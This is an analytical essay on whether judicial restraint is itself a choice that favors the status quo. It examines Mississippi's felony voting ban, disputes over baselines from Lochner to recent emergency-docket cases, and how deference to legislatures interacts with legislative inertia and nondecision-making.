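# Whether restraint is itself a substantive choice that favors the status quo

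## The argument and the three kinds of restraint

Restraint means holding back from a judgment or an intervention that one has the power to make. Its best-known form is judicial restraint, which Carle, in *The Failed Idea of Judicial Restraint* (2024), describes as the idea that judges should, for one reason or another, keep out of the affairs of democracy. Officials get similar advice, and AI assistants often get similar instructions. Critics reply that holding back is also a decision. They argue that restraint favors the status quo, because the existing rules remain in force while a judge stays silent, and that the judge has therefore taken a side. This reply conflates at least three claims, some of which are much better supported than others.

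A recent American case illustrates the critics' argument. Mississippi permanently bars people convicted of any of 23 felonies from voting. The list includes murder and rape, but also forgery and perjury. Residents who had served their sentences asked the US Supreme Court to rule that a lifetime ban on people in their position is cruel and unusual punishment, which the Eighth Amendment forbids. On January 27, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Hopkins v. Watson*, the Court declined to hear the case, so the ban stayed in force. The justices gave no reasons, and none noted a dissent, according to the Mississippi Free Press' *U.S. Supreme Court Leaves Mississippi's Jim Crow-Era Felony Voting Ban in Place*.

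There is little doubt about the purpose of Mississippi's voting ban. In 1890, according to SCOTUSblog, the state revised its list of disqualifying crimes, dropping those that white residents committed more often and adding those more common among Black residents. James K. Vardaman, one of the drafters, said that year's constitutional convention had met for no other purpose than to remove Black people from politics. People can regain the vote only through a governor's pardon or a two-thirds vote in both houses of the legislature, and few succeed. Hutzler (2026), in *Will Mississippi's Jim Crow-era voting ban save GOP Senate seat?*, cites an estimate by the Sentencing Project, which campaigns against mass incarceration, that 68,731 people are barred from voting, roughly 3% of the eligible voting population. Of these, 47,932 have finished their sentences.

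### Why anyone asks judges to hold back

The residents wanted the Court to use judicial review, the power to refuse to apply a law because it conflicts with the constitution. The text of the US Constitution does not directly address this power. Alexander Hamilton defended it in Federalist No. 78, one of the essays he and two allies wrote to win support for the Constitution, and the Supreme Court claimed it in *Marbury v. Madison* in 1803. Hamilton expected the courts to be the weakest branch of government. Others were less sure, because federal judges hold their seats for life, subject only to good behavior. An opponent of the Constitution who wrote under the name Brutus complained, "No errors they may commit can be corrected by any power above them."

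That worry is still the main reason for restraint. In *The Virtues of Judicial Self-Restraint*, Haun (2018) argues that a free people has two kinds of liberty, the individual's liberty against the state and a community's "liberty to make laws" that reflect its own values and experience. A judge who strikes down a statute in the name of individual liberty reduces the community's liberty. Alexander Bickel, the Yale law professor on whom Haun relies, called judicial review "a deviant institution in American democracy" because it lets unelected judges overrule elected officials. Lawyers call this the counter-majoritarian difficulty.

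By Carle's account, the idea of restraint took shape in the late nineteenth century in the writings of the law professor James Bradley Thayer, after the Court had struck down key parts of the civil rights statutes that Congress passed following the Civil War. This history complicates the association of restraint with indifference to racial injustice, because the judges of that period did much of their damage by intervening.

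### Three ways of holding back

*Judicial Minimalism in the Lower Courts*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, distinguishes three practices that are often given the same name. They differ in how much the judge decides.

A judge may decline to rule on the question at all. Bickel defended the techniques for doing this as the "passive virtues". The Supreme Court's silence in *Hopkins* is an example.

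A court that defers still rules, but it accepts another body's answer unless that answer is clearly wrong. Thayer argued that judges should uphold a statute unless it is plainly unconstitutional. The Mississippi case also includes an example of deference, from a lower court. In 2024 the full Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state, rejected the residents' claim against the ban by 13 votes to 6 and told them that legislators, not courts, must decide whether to change the law.

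Minimalism, as the law professor Cass Sunstein popularized the term, means ruling narrowly and shallowly. A minimalist decision covers few cases beyond the one at hand and rests on as little theory as possible. In *Fulton v. City of Philadelphia* (2021), the Supreme Court sided with a Catholic foster care agency that would not certify same-sex couples as foster parents. The Court relied largely on the terms of the city's contract and declined the agency's request to overrule a broader precedent on religious freedom. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but criticized the ruling's narrowness.

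These practices leave different things in place, which complicates any general statement about restraint and the status quo. Philadelphia lost in *Fulton* and had to change its conduct, but the legal doctrine survived. When the Supreme Court declines to decide a case, the lower court's ruling stands, and that ruling may itself change the status quo. In 2023 a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit held Mississippi's ban unconstitutional, but the full court later reversed that ruling. If the panel's ruling had stood, the Supreme Court would have helped to end the ban by declining to decide the case.

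### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the critics' argument runs as follows.

1. Holding back is one of several options open to the decision-maker.
2. While the decision-maker holds back, something continues.
3. What continues is the prevailing arrangement.
4. Whoever picks an option answers for its result.
5. Whoever picks an option approves of its result.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition, since nobody can hold back from what they have no power to do. Premise 2 is hard to dispute. Premise 3 is true of *Hopkins*, but the 2023 panel ruling shows that it does not hold in every case. The last two premises are different in kind, and information about what happened after a court's silence could not establish them.

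The *causal claim* is that restraint makes existing arrangements more likely to continue. It needs the first three premises, and the critic must also say which alternative the Court should have taken, because "more likely" involves a comparison. If the Court had heard *Hopkins* and ruled for the residents, the ban would have ended for people who have served their sentences. Refusing to hear the case plainly helped the ban compared with that ruling, but it helped less than a ruling upholding the ban would have, since a refusal leaves the question open for the next case. Declining to decide is often not the option most favorable to the status quo.

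The causal claim fails in a given case if the arrangement would have lasted as long had the judges acted, or if their staying out hastened its end. Either is plausible, because legislatures can change what courts leave alone. Watford (2026), in *Some voters with felony convictions face new rules for the midterms*, counted at least eight states that advanced or enacted laws that year on voting by people with felony convictions or in prison. Virginia long had a ban much like Mississippi's. Bedillion (2026), in *Virginia May Automatically Restore Voting Rights After Prison. What About Mississippi?*, reports that Governor Abigail Spanberger restored the vote to more than 100,000 people, and that a proposal for automatic restoration went before the voters in November 2026. But earlier that year a federal judge had also ruled that Virginia's ban violated a Reconstruction-era law, and that decision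 alone gave thousands of people their vote back. Virginia therefore provides evidence for both sides, since politicians acted without the courts and a court ruling brought further change. In Mississippi, where court challenges failed, much less has changed. The causal claim would predict this, but a comparison of two states is weak evidence.

The justices have argued about this. In *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which opened marriage to same-sex couples in every state, Kennedy (2015) answered a plea for patience by recalling *Bowers v. Hardwick*, the 1986 decision that upheld a Georgia law against same-sex intimacy. The Court did not overrule *Bowers* until 2003, and whatever caution the justices of 1986 had intended, Kennedy wrote, "men and women were harmed in the interim." Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting in *Obergefell*, pointed out that voters and legislators in eleven states and the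 District of Columbia had already changed their marriage laws. He warned that taking the issue away from them would make the change harder for many people to accept. If he was right, intervention has a drawback that counting the years under a bad law does not capture.

The causal claim is also narrower than people tend to assume. The Court's silence left the voting ban in place, and Hutzler wrote on the day after the 2026 midterm election that the ban might save the seat of Mississippi's Republican senator, Cindy Hyde-Smith. But her Democratic challenger, Scott Colom, won, according to PBS News' *Scott Colom wins Senate election in Mississippi* (2026). *Democrat Scott Colom projected to win Mississippi Senate race* (Kupfer and Note, 2026) put his lead at 4,585 votes when the first projections came in.

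The *responsibility claim* is that whoever holds back answers for what continues. It adds premise 4 to the causal claim, and as it stands that premise covers too many people. Mississippi's governor could have issued pardons, its legislators could have passed bills, and voters elsewhere could have made the ban a national issue. If picking an option is enough, all of them answer for the ban as much as the justices do. Some critics will accept that, but most will want to add a condition that singles out the judges, such as a duty to act that comes with the office. The dispute is then about whether judges have such a duty. Roberts quotes a speech Kennedy gave in 1986, long before *Obergefell*, which said in effect that a just society may recognize rights that its judges have no authority to enforce. A judge who believes this can concede every causal point and still deny responsibility. The claim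 would be refuted by a good argument that the duty lay with someone else, or that people answer much less for what they allow than for what they do.

The *endorsement claim* is that holding back approves, or communicates approval of, what continues. It needs premise 5, and premise 5 is false as a general rule, because people regularly let things stand that they dislike. In *Snope v. Brown*, decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to Maryland's ban on the AR-15, a popular semi-automatic rifle. Kavanaugh (2025), in *Snope v. Brown*, did not join the three justices who wanted to take the case. Yet he called the lower court's decision in favor of the ban "questionable", said that the challengers had a strong argument, and added that a refusal to hear a case does not mean that the Court agrees with the decision below. He wanted to see what other appeals courts made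 of the issue, and expected the justices to take it up within a term or two. One may hold him responsible for the delay, as Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent comes near to doing when it objects that the Court had avoided the question for a full decade. It would be odd to say that he approved of the Maryland ban. (The case is also a reminder that the arrangement which survives a court's silence need not be a conservative one.)

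A weaker version of the endorsement claim, about what the public takes a ruling to endorse rather than what the judge privately thinks, is more plausible and can be tested with evidence about audiences. The kind of restraint probably matters here. Kennedy wrote that a ruling upholding the marriage bans would "teach the Nation" that they fit the country's basic commitments, which is a charge of endorsement. His objection to waiting for narrower cases to resolve the issue was only about its effect, that couples would remain without their rights.

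### Restraint as a choice about who decides

Many defenders of restraint grant that it lets the status quo continue but deny that this makes it a substantive choice. They argue that a judge who holds back in a dispute over marriage, guns or the vote is deciding only who should settle it. In his *Obergefell* dissent, Roberts wrote that the question was not whether marriage should include same-sex couples but whether that decision belonged to the people or to "five lawyers who happen to hold commissions".

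*Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit 1999) provides terms for the distinction. People who find case-by-case judgment burdensome, or who expect to make mistakes, often choose a strategy in advance, such as adopting a rule, delegating the decision, or moving in small steps. Choosing such a strategy is a second-order decision, and the ordinary judgment it replaces or simplifies is a first-order one. Deference closely resembles delegation, and minimalism resembles moving in small steps. *Second-Order Perfectionism* (Sunstein 2007) applies the idea to constitutional law. Sunstein argues that Thayer's rule is best defended as a response to the fallibility of federal judges, whereas the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, a leading opponent of minimalism, offers a first-order theory that asks judges to put the Constitution's ideals in their best light.

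The distinction matters because a second-order rule can work against the person who adopts it. Judges who follow Thayer must uphold laws they detest, and they cannot know beforehand which laws those will be. The rule that leaves Mississippi's voting ban in place would also have preserved the Missouri Compromise, the act of Congress limiting the spread of slavery that the Supreme Court struck down in *Dred Scott* in 1857. Roberts cites that decision as the hard lesson behind restraint. Restraint can therefore preserve the existing law in every case and still have no settled political direction over a century, at least if judges apply it consistently.

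The defense is weaker for a single case than for a general policy. A judge may not know what the policy will preserve when adopting it, but does know when applying it to Mississippi in 2024. Choosing who decides can also largely determine the answer. The Fifth Circuit left the voting ban to the state's legislators, and the people who lost their vote under the ban cannot vote for those legislators. Some defenders of restraint would make an exception for laws that shape the electorate, but a judge would then have to say which laws those are and what is wrong with them, which comes close to ruling on the ban itself.

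## What counts as the status quo

Premise 3 of the critics' argument was that the prevailing arrangement is the one that continues while a judge holds back. Which arrangement prevails depends on the baseline, the state of affairs against which something counts as a change. The same ruling can therefore count as a change or as a return to the status quo. If a court strikes down a limit on working hours that took effect last month, it overturns the current law but restores last year's. People who say that a court "left things as they were" have already picked a baseline, often without noticing.

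### *Lochner* and the common-law baseline

The best-known American dispute about baselines concerns *Lochner v. New York* (1905). In 1895 New York limited bakery employees to ten hours a day and sixty hours a week. A court fined Joseph Lochner, a Utica bakery owner, $50 for letting an employee work longer. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four. Justice Rufus Peckham wrote for the majority that the law interfered with employers' and workers' freedom to make contracts, which the majority found in the Fourteenth Amendment's protection of liberty. Peckham accepted that a state may protect its workers' health, but did not think baking dangerous enough to justify the limit. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied in dissent that the Constitution adopts no particular economic theory.

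Most lawyers came to treat *Lochner* as a failure of restraint, but Sunstein offered a different diagnosis in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987) and developed it in *The Partial Constitution* (1993). According to Bernstein's *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (2003), Sunstein thought the judges' main error was to see market relations under the common law as part of nature. The common law consists of rules on property, contract and injury that judges have built up case by case. If those rules are natural, New York's limit on working hours took something from employers and gave it to workers, so the state owed employers a justification. But if they are law like any other, the limit replaced one legal rule with another.

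Sunstein calls this way of thinking status quo neutrality. In a passage quoted in Robert Bennett's *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes* (1994), he defines it broadly, as taking as the baseline whatever people and groups now have, including their property, income, legal entitlements and even preferences. Departing from that baseline then looks partisan, while "respect for the status quo signals neutrality."

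*The Constitution of Reasons* (West, 1994), a largely sympathetic review, sets out Sunstein's argument against treating the status quo as neutral. Markets could not exist without contract and property law, which the state makes and enforces. When a legislature fails to act against pollution or discrimination, it therefore leaves in place a situation that earlier law helped to create. Sunstein concludes that a government needs a reason for keeping a rule as much as for changing one, and that the reason must appeal to the public interest.

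Suppose the owner of a shopping center has the police remove someone handing out leaflets. The state has restricted speech along with the owner, because the police are enforcing trespass law, and a legislature could have written that law to let people hand out leaflets there. This is what Sunstein means when he writes that "there is no such thing as no regulation of speech" under a system of property rights.

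The argument implies that restraint does not always preserve the status quo. In *Lochner* the judges protected the social status quo, the existing distribution of rights, resources and practices, by intervening. Had they held back, bakers would have kept their shorter hours. West observes that, on Sunstein's view, judges should accept laws that correct an unjust distribution but also examine common-law rules that they would normally leave alone. Sunstein left most of the correcting to legislatures because he thought courts that did it would displace democratic debate. Critics of restraint can therefore borrow his point that inaction is not neutral, but they need a further argument that judges should be the ones to act.

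### Whether the judges of 1905 thought this way

Bernstein, a legal historian, calls three of Sunstein's historical claims "demonstrably incorrect": that judges of the *Lochner* period believed the common law was part of nature, that they were trying to protect a "natural" distribution of wealth from redistribution, and that the Court later abandoned *Lochner* because it had discovered that government inaction was the wrong baseline. Bernstein adds that four of the justices sitting when Bernstein wrote had accepted Sunstein's account.

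In *Holden v. Hardy* (1898), the Court upheld Utah's eight-hour limit for miners, so its members did not reject every departure from common-law contract. A defender of Sunstein could reply that Utah had to give a reason, the danger of mining, while nobody asked the mine owners to justify longer hours. The term "status quo neutrality" describes that asymmetry, whatever the judges believed about nature. Sunstein can support his account of the Court's change of course with *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* (1937), which upheld a minimum wage for women. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the community need not provide a "subsidy for unconscionable employers". Hughes thus treated low pay as something the public gives to employers, which is Sunstein's point, but this was one remark in an opinion that also had other grounds.

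If Bernstein is right, lawyers can no longer cite *Lochner* as an error of this kind that the Court made and then recognized. That would be a loss for Sunstein, who wanted the argument to rest on American constitutional history. But the claim that legislatures and courts make property law is true whatever Peckham thought.

### Bennett's doubts about the concept

Bennett, then dean of Northwestern University's law school, agreed that constitutional law has a problem with baselines. He doubted that Sunstein's concept of status quo neutrality was usable for dealing with it, partly because the meaning of "status quo" shifts. In many passages it means the distribution of property under the common law, but elsewhere it means a set of opinions. Sunstein argued, for instance, that lawyers see obscenity law as neutral because it follows community standards, and see laws against pornography as partisan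 because they rest on less widely accepted ideas about equality between men and women. Bennett replied that if this is status quo neutrality, the term covers any widely held belief that Sunstein happens to dispute.

He also pointed out that Sunstein relied on the baseline the book attacks. *The Partial Constitution* defends private property at length, on the grounds that it protects expectations, encourages investment and gives citizens some independence from the state. It calls for extensive regulation of broadcasters but only mild regulation of newspapers, a distinction American law already made and many scholars considered unprincipled.

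Bennett's sharpest example is a 1988 case in which the Court let the government deny food stamps to strikers. Sunstein suggested that the decision might be defensible because a government may reserve scarce resources for people in real need. Bennett asked why the government could not then fine the strikers, who would lose money either way. The two differ only if one assumes that the savings belong to the striker and the food stamps to the government, which is the common law's view of property.

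Sunstein wanted reasons to replace the status quo, but according to Bennett he never explained what counts as a reason. Social Security, farm support and child labor laws all favor some interests over others, and whether that is acceptable is a question of values. Bennett thought that respect for what exists could itself be a reason. Parents keep custody of their children unless they give them up, abuse them or are seriously unable to care for them. Probably no one has data showing that this rule is best, yet few people would want to settle custody from scratch, partly because families have lived with the rule for so long. Bennett argued more generally that practices that were too repugnant would not have lasted, at least in a society where people remain able to change them.

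Under the last condition, the age of Mississippi's voting ban is poor evidence that its costs are tolerable, because the people who bear them have no vote. Bennett's argument is much stronger for the custody rule, since most parents can vote.

### Whether the charge survives

A defender of restraint can use Sunstein's own argument in reply. If no baseline is neutral, every decision favors some state of affairs, so restraint can't be singled out for doing so. Bennett describes a similar problem in an older debate about the Constitution, which mostly limits what the state does. Scholars noticed that the state requires, forbids or tolerates everything, so in a sense it is always acting, and many concluded that the requirement of "state action" served no independent purpose. Similarly, a charge that applies equally to every possible decision gives no reason to reject restraint in particular.

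The defender is right to reject the broad charge that restraint is biased because it departs from neutrality, but a critic can still make a narrower charge by naming the baseline that restraint favors. For example, a critic can say that the Supreme Court's silence in *Hopkins* left Mississippi's ban in force, and anyone can check that claim. The choice of baseline hardly mattered in that case, because by January 2025 the state's constitution, the practice at the polls and the latest court ruling all gave the same one.

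The critic still has to say what is wrong with the ban. Its racist purpose is a good answer, but it would be just as good if Mississippi had adopted the ban last year. Under Sunstein's argument, then, judges cannot defend a ruling by saying that they changed nothing and so have nothing to justify, but they still need another basis for deciding how to rule.

### A blocked policy

In *Hopkins* the possible baselines coincided, but they differ when a government adopts a new policy and somebody sues to stop it. The suit may take years, so the challenger usually begins by asking a district court, the lowest general federal court, for a preliminary injunction, which forbids officials to enforce the policy until the case is over. If the challenger gets one, the government can ask a court of appeals, and then the Supreme Court, for a stay, which pauses the injunction. The Congressional Research Service's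 *The "Interim Docket" or "Shadow Docket"* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that both orders are meant to preserve the status quo while the case is pending. But a stay undoes what the injunction did, so the two orders cannot both preserve the same status quo.

*Labrador v. Poe* (Supreme Court, 2024) shows how hard it can be to identify the status quo. In 2023 Idaho banned several medical treatments for transgender minors, including puberty blockers and surgery, starting January 1, 2024. Two minors and their parents sued. On December 26, 2023, a district court barred the state from enforcing any part of the law against anyone, and the court of appeals refused a stay. Idaho then asked the Supreme Court to pause the injunction for everyone except the two plaintiffs, and the Court agreed on April 15, 2024.

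Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in a concurring opinion that Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined, considered the suggestion that the Court should simply preserve the status quo in such cases. He listed four things that this might mean:

- the situation before the government adopted the law
- the situation after adoption but before any injunction
- the situation after the district court's ruling
- the situation after the court of appeals' ruling.

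Justice Kavanaugh wrote that each definition of the status quo is defensible and that there is no principled reason to use any one of them in all cases. Barrett had called the status quo a "tricky metric" in an earlier case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Kavanaugh's Concurrence in Labrador v. Poe*.

In Idaho, three of the four supported refusing the state's request. Only the law as enacted, without an injunction, supported granting it, and that law had never been in force, because the injunction came six days before the law was due to take effect.

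Kavanaugh argued that a fixed definition would not help even if the justices could agree on one. Always restoring the situation before a law would let challengers block plainly valid laws for years, while always letting the new law operate would let governments enforce plainly unconstitutional ones for just as long. So he concluded that when the harms are serious on both sides, the justices have to ask who is likely to win in the end. He thereby concedes a good deal to the critics of restraint, since a judge who looked for a neutral holding position would end up assessing the merits. But in *Labrador* itself, at least five justices were concerned with the breadth of the injunction, and they did not have to judge whether Idaho may ban the treatments.

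The justices also disagreed about what restraint required. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, wanted the Court to respect the two lower courts and wait its turn. Justice Neil Gorsuch asked how it could serve restraint to let a single judge suspend, for years, a law that the people's representatives had passed. Both could claim to be recommending restraint, because Jackson favored deference to judges and Gorsuch deference to a legislature. The Court may refuse to hear an ordinary appeal, as it did in *Hopkins*, but neither justice could recommend declining to decide here because, as Kavanaugh pointed out, the Court must either grant or deny an emergency application.

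### Whether blocking a policy harms the government

The same problem arose on a national scale in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025). On the day of his second inauguration, President Donald Trump signed an order denying citizenship to children born in the United States if their mothers were in the country unlawfully or temporarily and their fathers were neither citizens nor permanent residents. Three district courts blocked the order nationwide. On June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court voted six to three to limit the injunctions to what the plaintiffs themselves needed, reasoning that federal courts probably lack the power to protect people who have not sued. It did not consider whether the order was lawful.

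A party seeking a stay must show irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later victory could not undo. Barrett, writing for the majority, found that the injunctions themselves caused such harm, because a court intrudes on another branch when it stops the government from applying its policy to people outside the lawsuit.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, called citizenship by birth a "centuries-long status quo" and denied that a few more months of it could injure the government. According to SCOTUSblog, Washington State's solicitor general had similarly argued that being told to follow 125 years of settled law is not an emergency. Sotomayor also asked whether an injunction would harm the government if the president had barred women from unemployment benefits. The majority answered that it was not ruling on the citizenship order, and that an injunction beyond a court's authority harms the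 government even if the policy turns out to be illegal.

This was a dispute about baselines too. Harm means ending up worse off than one would otherwise have been, and the two sides disagreed about which alternative to use for that comparison. Barrett compared the injunctions with a world in which the president's policy applied to people who had not sued, while Sotomayor compared them with the law as it stood before the policy.

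In *The Regrettable Rebirth of "Irreparable Harm to the Government"* (2026), Yaradi traces the majority's view of harm to a 1977 opinion by Justice William Rehnquist. Rehnquist, writing about a state statute, reasoned that a state suffers irreparable injury whenever a court blocks a law enacted by its people's representatives. Yaradi objects that the doctrine's justifications generally do not fit the executive actions that the Trump administration defended in 2025. Yaradi also finds that the justices often put a "thumb on the scale" by counting the government's harm while leaving out the challengers' harm and the public interest.

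The administration won 20 of 25 such decisions in 2025, but that figure is weak evidence of a tilt. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration may have won so often because it picked its cases carefully. Yaradi's point about what the opinions weigh and omit is better evidence. (Whether the justices' votes follow party is a separate question.)

One response is to use different baselines for different policies. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Kavanaugh's CASA Concurrence Moves Away From Abstractions About The Shadow Docket* (2025), the law professor Josh Blackman proposes that statutes should take effect while the courts consider them, because voters can hold legislators accountable. For executive actions, he would presume in favor of the situation before the action. Under this rule, Idaho could have enforced its law during the lawsuit, and the citizenship order would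 normally have stayed blocked. The rule is clear, and it responds to Gorsuch's worry about lone judges suspending statutes. But the baselines are not neutral, because Blackman bases them on a view about which laws have democratic support, and someone with a different view of democracy would choose different ones.

### What refusing and granting do

The government asked the Supreme Court to act in *Labrador* and *CASA*, but in *NetChoice, LLC v. Fitch* (August 2025) the request came from the challenger. A district court had blocked a Mississippi law on age checks for social media, and the Fifth Circuit had lifted the block. The Supreme Court declined to restore the block, as Techdirt reported. Kavanaugh agreed because he thought the challenger had not shown that the balance of harms was in its favor. Yet he also wrote that the challenger was likely to win, and noted that seven other district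 courts had blocked similar state laws. Because the Court held back, Mississippi could enforce a law that he thought was probably unconstitutional.

The table gives the answer that would have preserved each of Kavanaugh's four baselines in the three cases.

| Baseline | *Labrador* | *CASA* | *NetChoice* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | Refuse | Refuse | Grant |
| Policy adopted, no injunction yet | Grant | Grant | Refuse |
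| After the district court's ruling | Refuse | Refuse | Grant |
| After the court of appeals' ruling | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Only the last row is the same in every column. The lower court's ruling stands, as it does when a court refuses to hear an appeal, and whether any older arrangement survives depends on who won in the lower court. So the causal claim that restraint favors the status quo has almost no content for these cases until the critic specifies which arrangement counts as the status quo.

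Either ruling would have had significant consequences. If the Court had refused Idaho's request, the state could not have enforced any part of its law, possibly for years. That included the ban on surgery, even though no plaintiff had sought surgery. The Court granted the request, which let Idaho enforce the ban on treatment for every minor in the state except the two who had sued.

After *CASA*, people outside the lawsuits could still bring their own. But as Dorf on Law's *SCOTUS Ruling in Universal Injunction Case Treats Trump Like a Normal President* (2025) points out, suing takes knowledge, time and money, and the government may carry out an immigration policy before its targets get to court. Lawyers challenging the citizenship order brought a class action instead. A district court in New Hampshire provisionally recognized a nationwide class of affected children and blocked the order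 for all of them, according to *Pleasing Everyone And No One*, an article on the case that followed, *Trump v. Barbara*. The Supreme Court heard that case on April 1, 2026, and later decided the question of birthright citizenship that it had avoided the year before.

The Congressional Research Service warns that events often move faster than the courts, so a ruling on a stay may be the last one that matters. In July 2025 a district court restricted the grounds on which immigration agents could stop people in the Los Angeles area, and daily arrests there fell, according to *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo* (2026), a critical article named after the case. The Supreme Court paused the order that September. Enforcement then seems to have become more frequent and more violent, although the article acknowledges that this is harder to measure. Comparing arrests and enforcement before and after each ruling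 cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in the agencies' plans. But a ruling years later that the stops were illegal would do little for the people stopped in the meantime.

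## Keeping the same decision-maker and keeping society the same

Emergency cases such as *Labrador* involve policies that have barely begun. When a law has been in force for decades, people seldom dispute what the status quo is, but restraint can still preserve two different things: the social status quo and the power of the incumbent decision-maker, the person or body already entitled to settle the question. In disputes about statutes, the incumbent is usually a legislature, which can use its power to change society as well as to keep it the same.

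### Segregated schools and child labor

The Supreme Court has ruled both ways on school segregation and on child labor, so these subjects help separate the two effects. Mississippi's 1890 constitution required separate schools for white and nonwhite children. In *Gong Lum v. Rice* (1927), the Court let the state keep Martha Lum, a Chinese American girl, out of a white school. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), it struck down school segregation laws in several states, including a rule in South Carolina's 1895 constitution.

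Congress first restricted child labor in 1916. The Supreme Court struck that law down in 1918 by five votes to four, as the political scientist Robert Dahl recounts in *Decision-Making in a Democracy* (1957). Congress passed a new law in 1938, and the Court upheld it in 1941.

| | Court upholds the measure | Court strikes it down |
|---|---|---|
| Old measure | *Gong Lum v. Rice* (1927): Mississippi keeps its power over schools, and segregation continues. | *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954): states lose the power to segregate schools, and segregation loses its legal basis. |
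| New measure | *United States v. Darby* (1941): Congress keeps its power over working conditions, and federal limits on child labor stand. | *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918): Congress loses its new limits on child labor, and employers may go on hiring children where state law allows. |

In both cases in the middle column, the Court deferred and the legislature kept its power. Segregation continued in one case, while the law on child labor changed in the other. Deference therefore always favors whoever holds the power to decide, but it favors existing social arrangements only when that decision-maker is inactive or content with them. Mississippi's legislators were content with segregated schools in 1927, whereas Congress acted in 1938 to change the law on child labor. A court that intervenes takes power from the existing decision-maker, and in *Hammer*, as in *Lochner*, the Court's intervention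 protected the social status quo.

The table describes what the law allowed, but people's lives may change more slowly than the law. In *Dynamic, Regressive, or Obstructionist Courts*, Dixon (2024) reviews Gerald Rosenberg's argument that many famous rulings had little effect in practice. Dixon thinks courts can speed up or slow down change if they have enough public support.

Elections can also replace the incumbent faster than they replace the judges. When the Democrats became the dominant party in 1932, Republican presidents had appointed most federal judges, and many of those judges opposed President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal reforms. Judicial deference would then have favored the new majority and its plans for change. *Why Liberals and Conservatives Flipped on Judicial Restraint* treats this as a general pattern in which a newly dominant party faces judges the old one appointed,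 and its supporters therefore tend to distrust judicial review until they control the courts.

### An old law that brought change

In *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* (1937), the Court upheld a minimum-wage law that Washington State had passed in 1913, so the case is not another example of the Court letting a new law change society. Elsie Parrish, a hotel chambermaid, earned 25 cents an hour, according to EBSCO, which comes to $12 for a 48-hour week. The state minimum was $14.50. Parrish lost the job in 1935 and sued for the difference, $216.19.

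The hotel relied on *Adkins v. Children's Hospital* (1923), in which the Supreme Court had struck down a nearly identical law for the District of Columbia. The trial court ruled against Parrish, but the state's supreme court ruled for her. In the opinion reproduced in FindLaw's *West Coast Hotel Co. v. Parrish* (1937), Chief Justice Hughes overruled *Adkins*. He wrote that even if the policy's wisdom is debatable, "the Legislature is entitled to its judgment."

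The statute was more than 23 years old, yet a hotel could still pay less than it required and have a fair chance of winning in court. Upholding the law strengthened workers' position in Washington and in the many other states with similar laws. Predicting how a ruling will affect society therefore requires knowing how long people have actually lived under a measure, which may differ from the statute's age.

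Justice George Sutherland, dissenting with three others, rejected the appeal to self-restraint, which he placed "in the domain of will and not of judgment." If the Constitution stood in the way of desirable legislation, Sutherland argued, the only true remedy was for the people to amend it. On this view, the people are the existing decision-maker, and a court that strikes down a minimum wage leaves power with them. But Congress had tried that remedy for child labor in 1924, and the proposed amendment stalled because too many states resisted it, as Dahl reports. A decision-maker that can act only by amending the Constitution will almost never act.

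A new law can also protect people who already have an advantage. Bryden (1988), in *The Court and the Constitution*, argues that a minimum wage protects workers who have jobs from less skilled workers who would accept lower pay, and that zoning protects families with spacious houses from families who might build cheaper ones nearby. Zoning is the clearer example because a town may adopt a new zoning law to keep a neighborhood as it is. Many of the people it keeps out live in another city and cannot vote against the officials who passed it.

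### Why legislatures leave old laws alone

Some old laws survive even though legislators would not pass them today. In most American states, a repeal needs majorities in two chambers and usually the governor's agreement. If each of the three had an even chance of favoring a repeal, and each decided independently, all three would favor it one time in eight. Real decisions are not independent, because one party often controls all three. But opponents of a repeal generally need to win over only one of the three, while supporters need all of them.

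Defenders of an old law may not have to win a vote, because party leaders and committee chairs largely control which bills come up. A bill to change the law also competes for time with budgets, emergencies and the issues voters are angry about that year.

In work on judicial review, Dixon calls such obstacles burdens of inertia. According to a review in Jotwell, Dixon thinks courts can counter three democratic failures: these burdens, blind spots, and antidemocratic monopoly power. *The Relation Between Political Constitutionalism and Weak-Form Judicial Review* (2019) also mentions the burden of building a coalition, and adds that lawmakers cannot always foresee how a law will apply to individual cases. They may therefore leave in place a harsh result they never wanted.

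Dahl counted 78 cases up to the mid-1950s in which the Supreme Court had struck down provisions of federal law, about half of them more than four years after enactment. He used four years as a rough dividing line because the majority that passed a newer law is probably still in place, while an older law may be the work of a "dead" majority. Of the rulings made within four years, 23 concerned policies important to the majority, and Congress eventually reversed the Court's policy in 17 of these. The figures cover only federal laws, and some of the reversals took many years. Still, they suggest that an active legislature can undo much of what a court does to its policies. An old law that a court upholds, by contrast, can last without anyone's active support.

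This is why the two effects of deference often coincide. The court defers to protect the legislature's power, but the legislature does not use that power, so society stays the same.

But legislatures sometimes act quickly. After the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), several states soon acted to guarantee access to it, according to the research that Dixon reviews. Courts may also cause some legislative inactivity. Bryden argues that when people expect the Supreme Court to create new rights, reformers may wait for a ruling instead of doing the hard work of drafting bills and persuading opponents. If Bryden is right, legislatures would do somewhat more under a settled policy of deference than their present record suggests.

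### Questions that never reach the agenda

Defenders of deference often say that the existing decision-maker can always act. The Fifth Circuit made this argument when it told the residents challenging Mississippi's voting ban that any change was up to the legislature. Critics' best reply comes from "Two Faces of Power" (1962), an article about local politics by the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz. Many researchers at the time, including Dahl, studied power by looking at who got their way in actual decisions. Bachrach and Baratz objected that people also exercise power by keeping questions from coming up for decision.

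A year later, Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, defined nondecision-making as the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's dominant values, myths, institutions and procedures. They distinguished this from deciding not to act. A legislature that debates a repeal and votes it down has made a decision. But if no legislator introduces the bill because all of them know it would fail and its sponsor would suffer for it, the old law survives without the legislature ever considering repeal.

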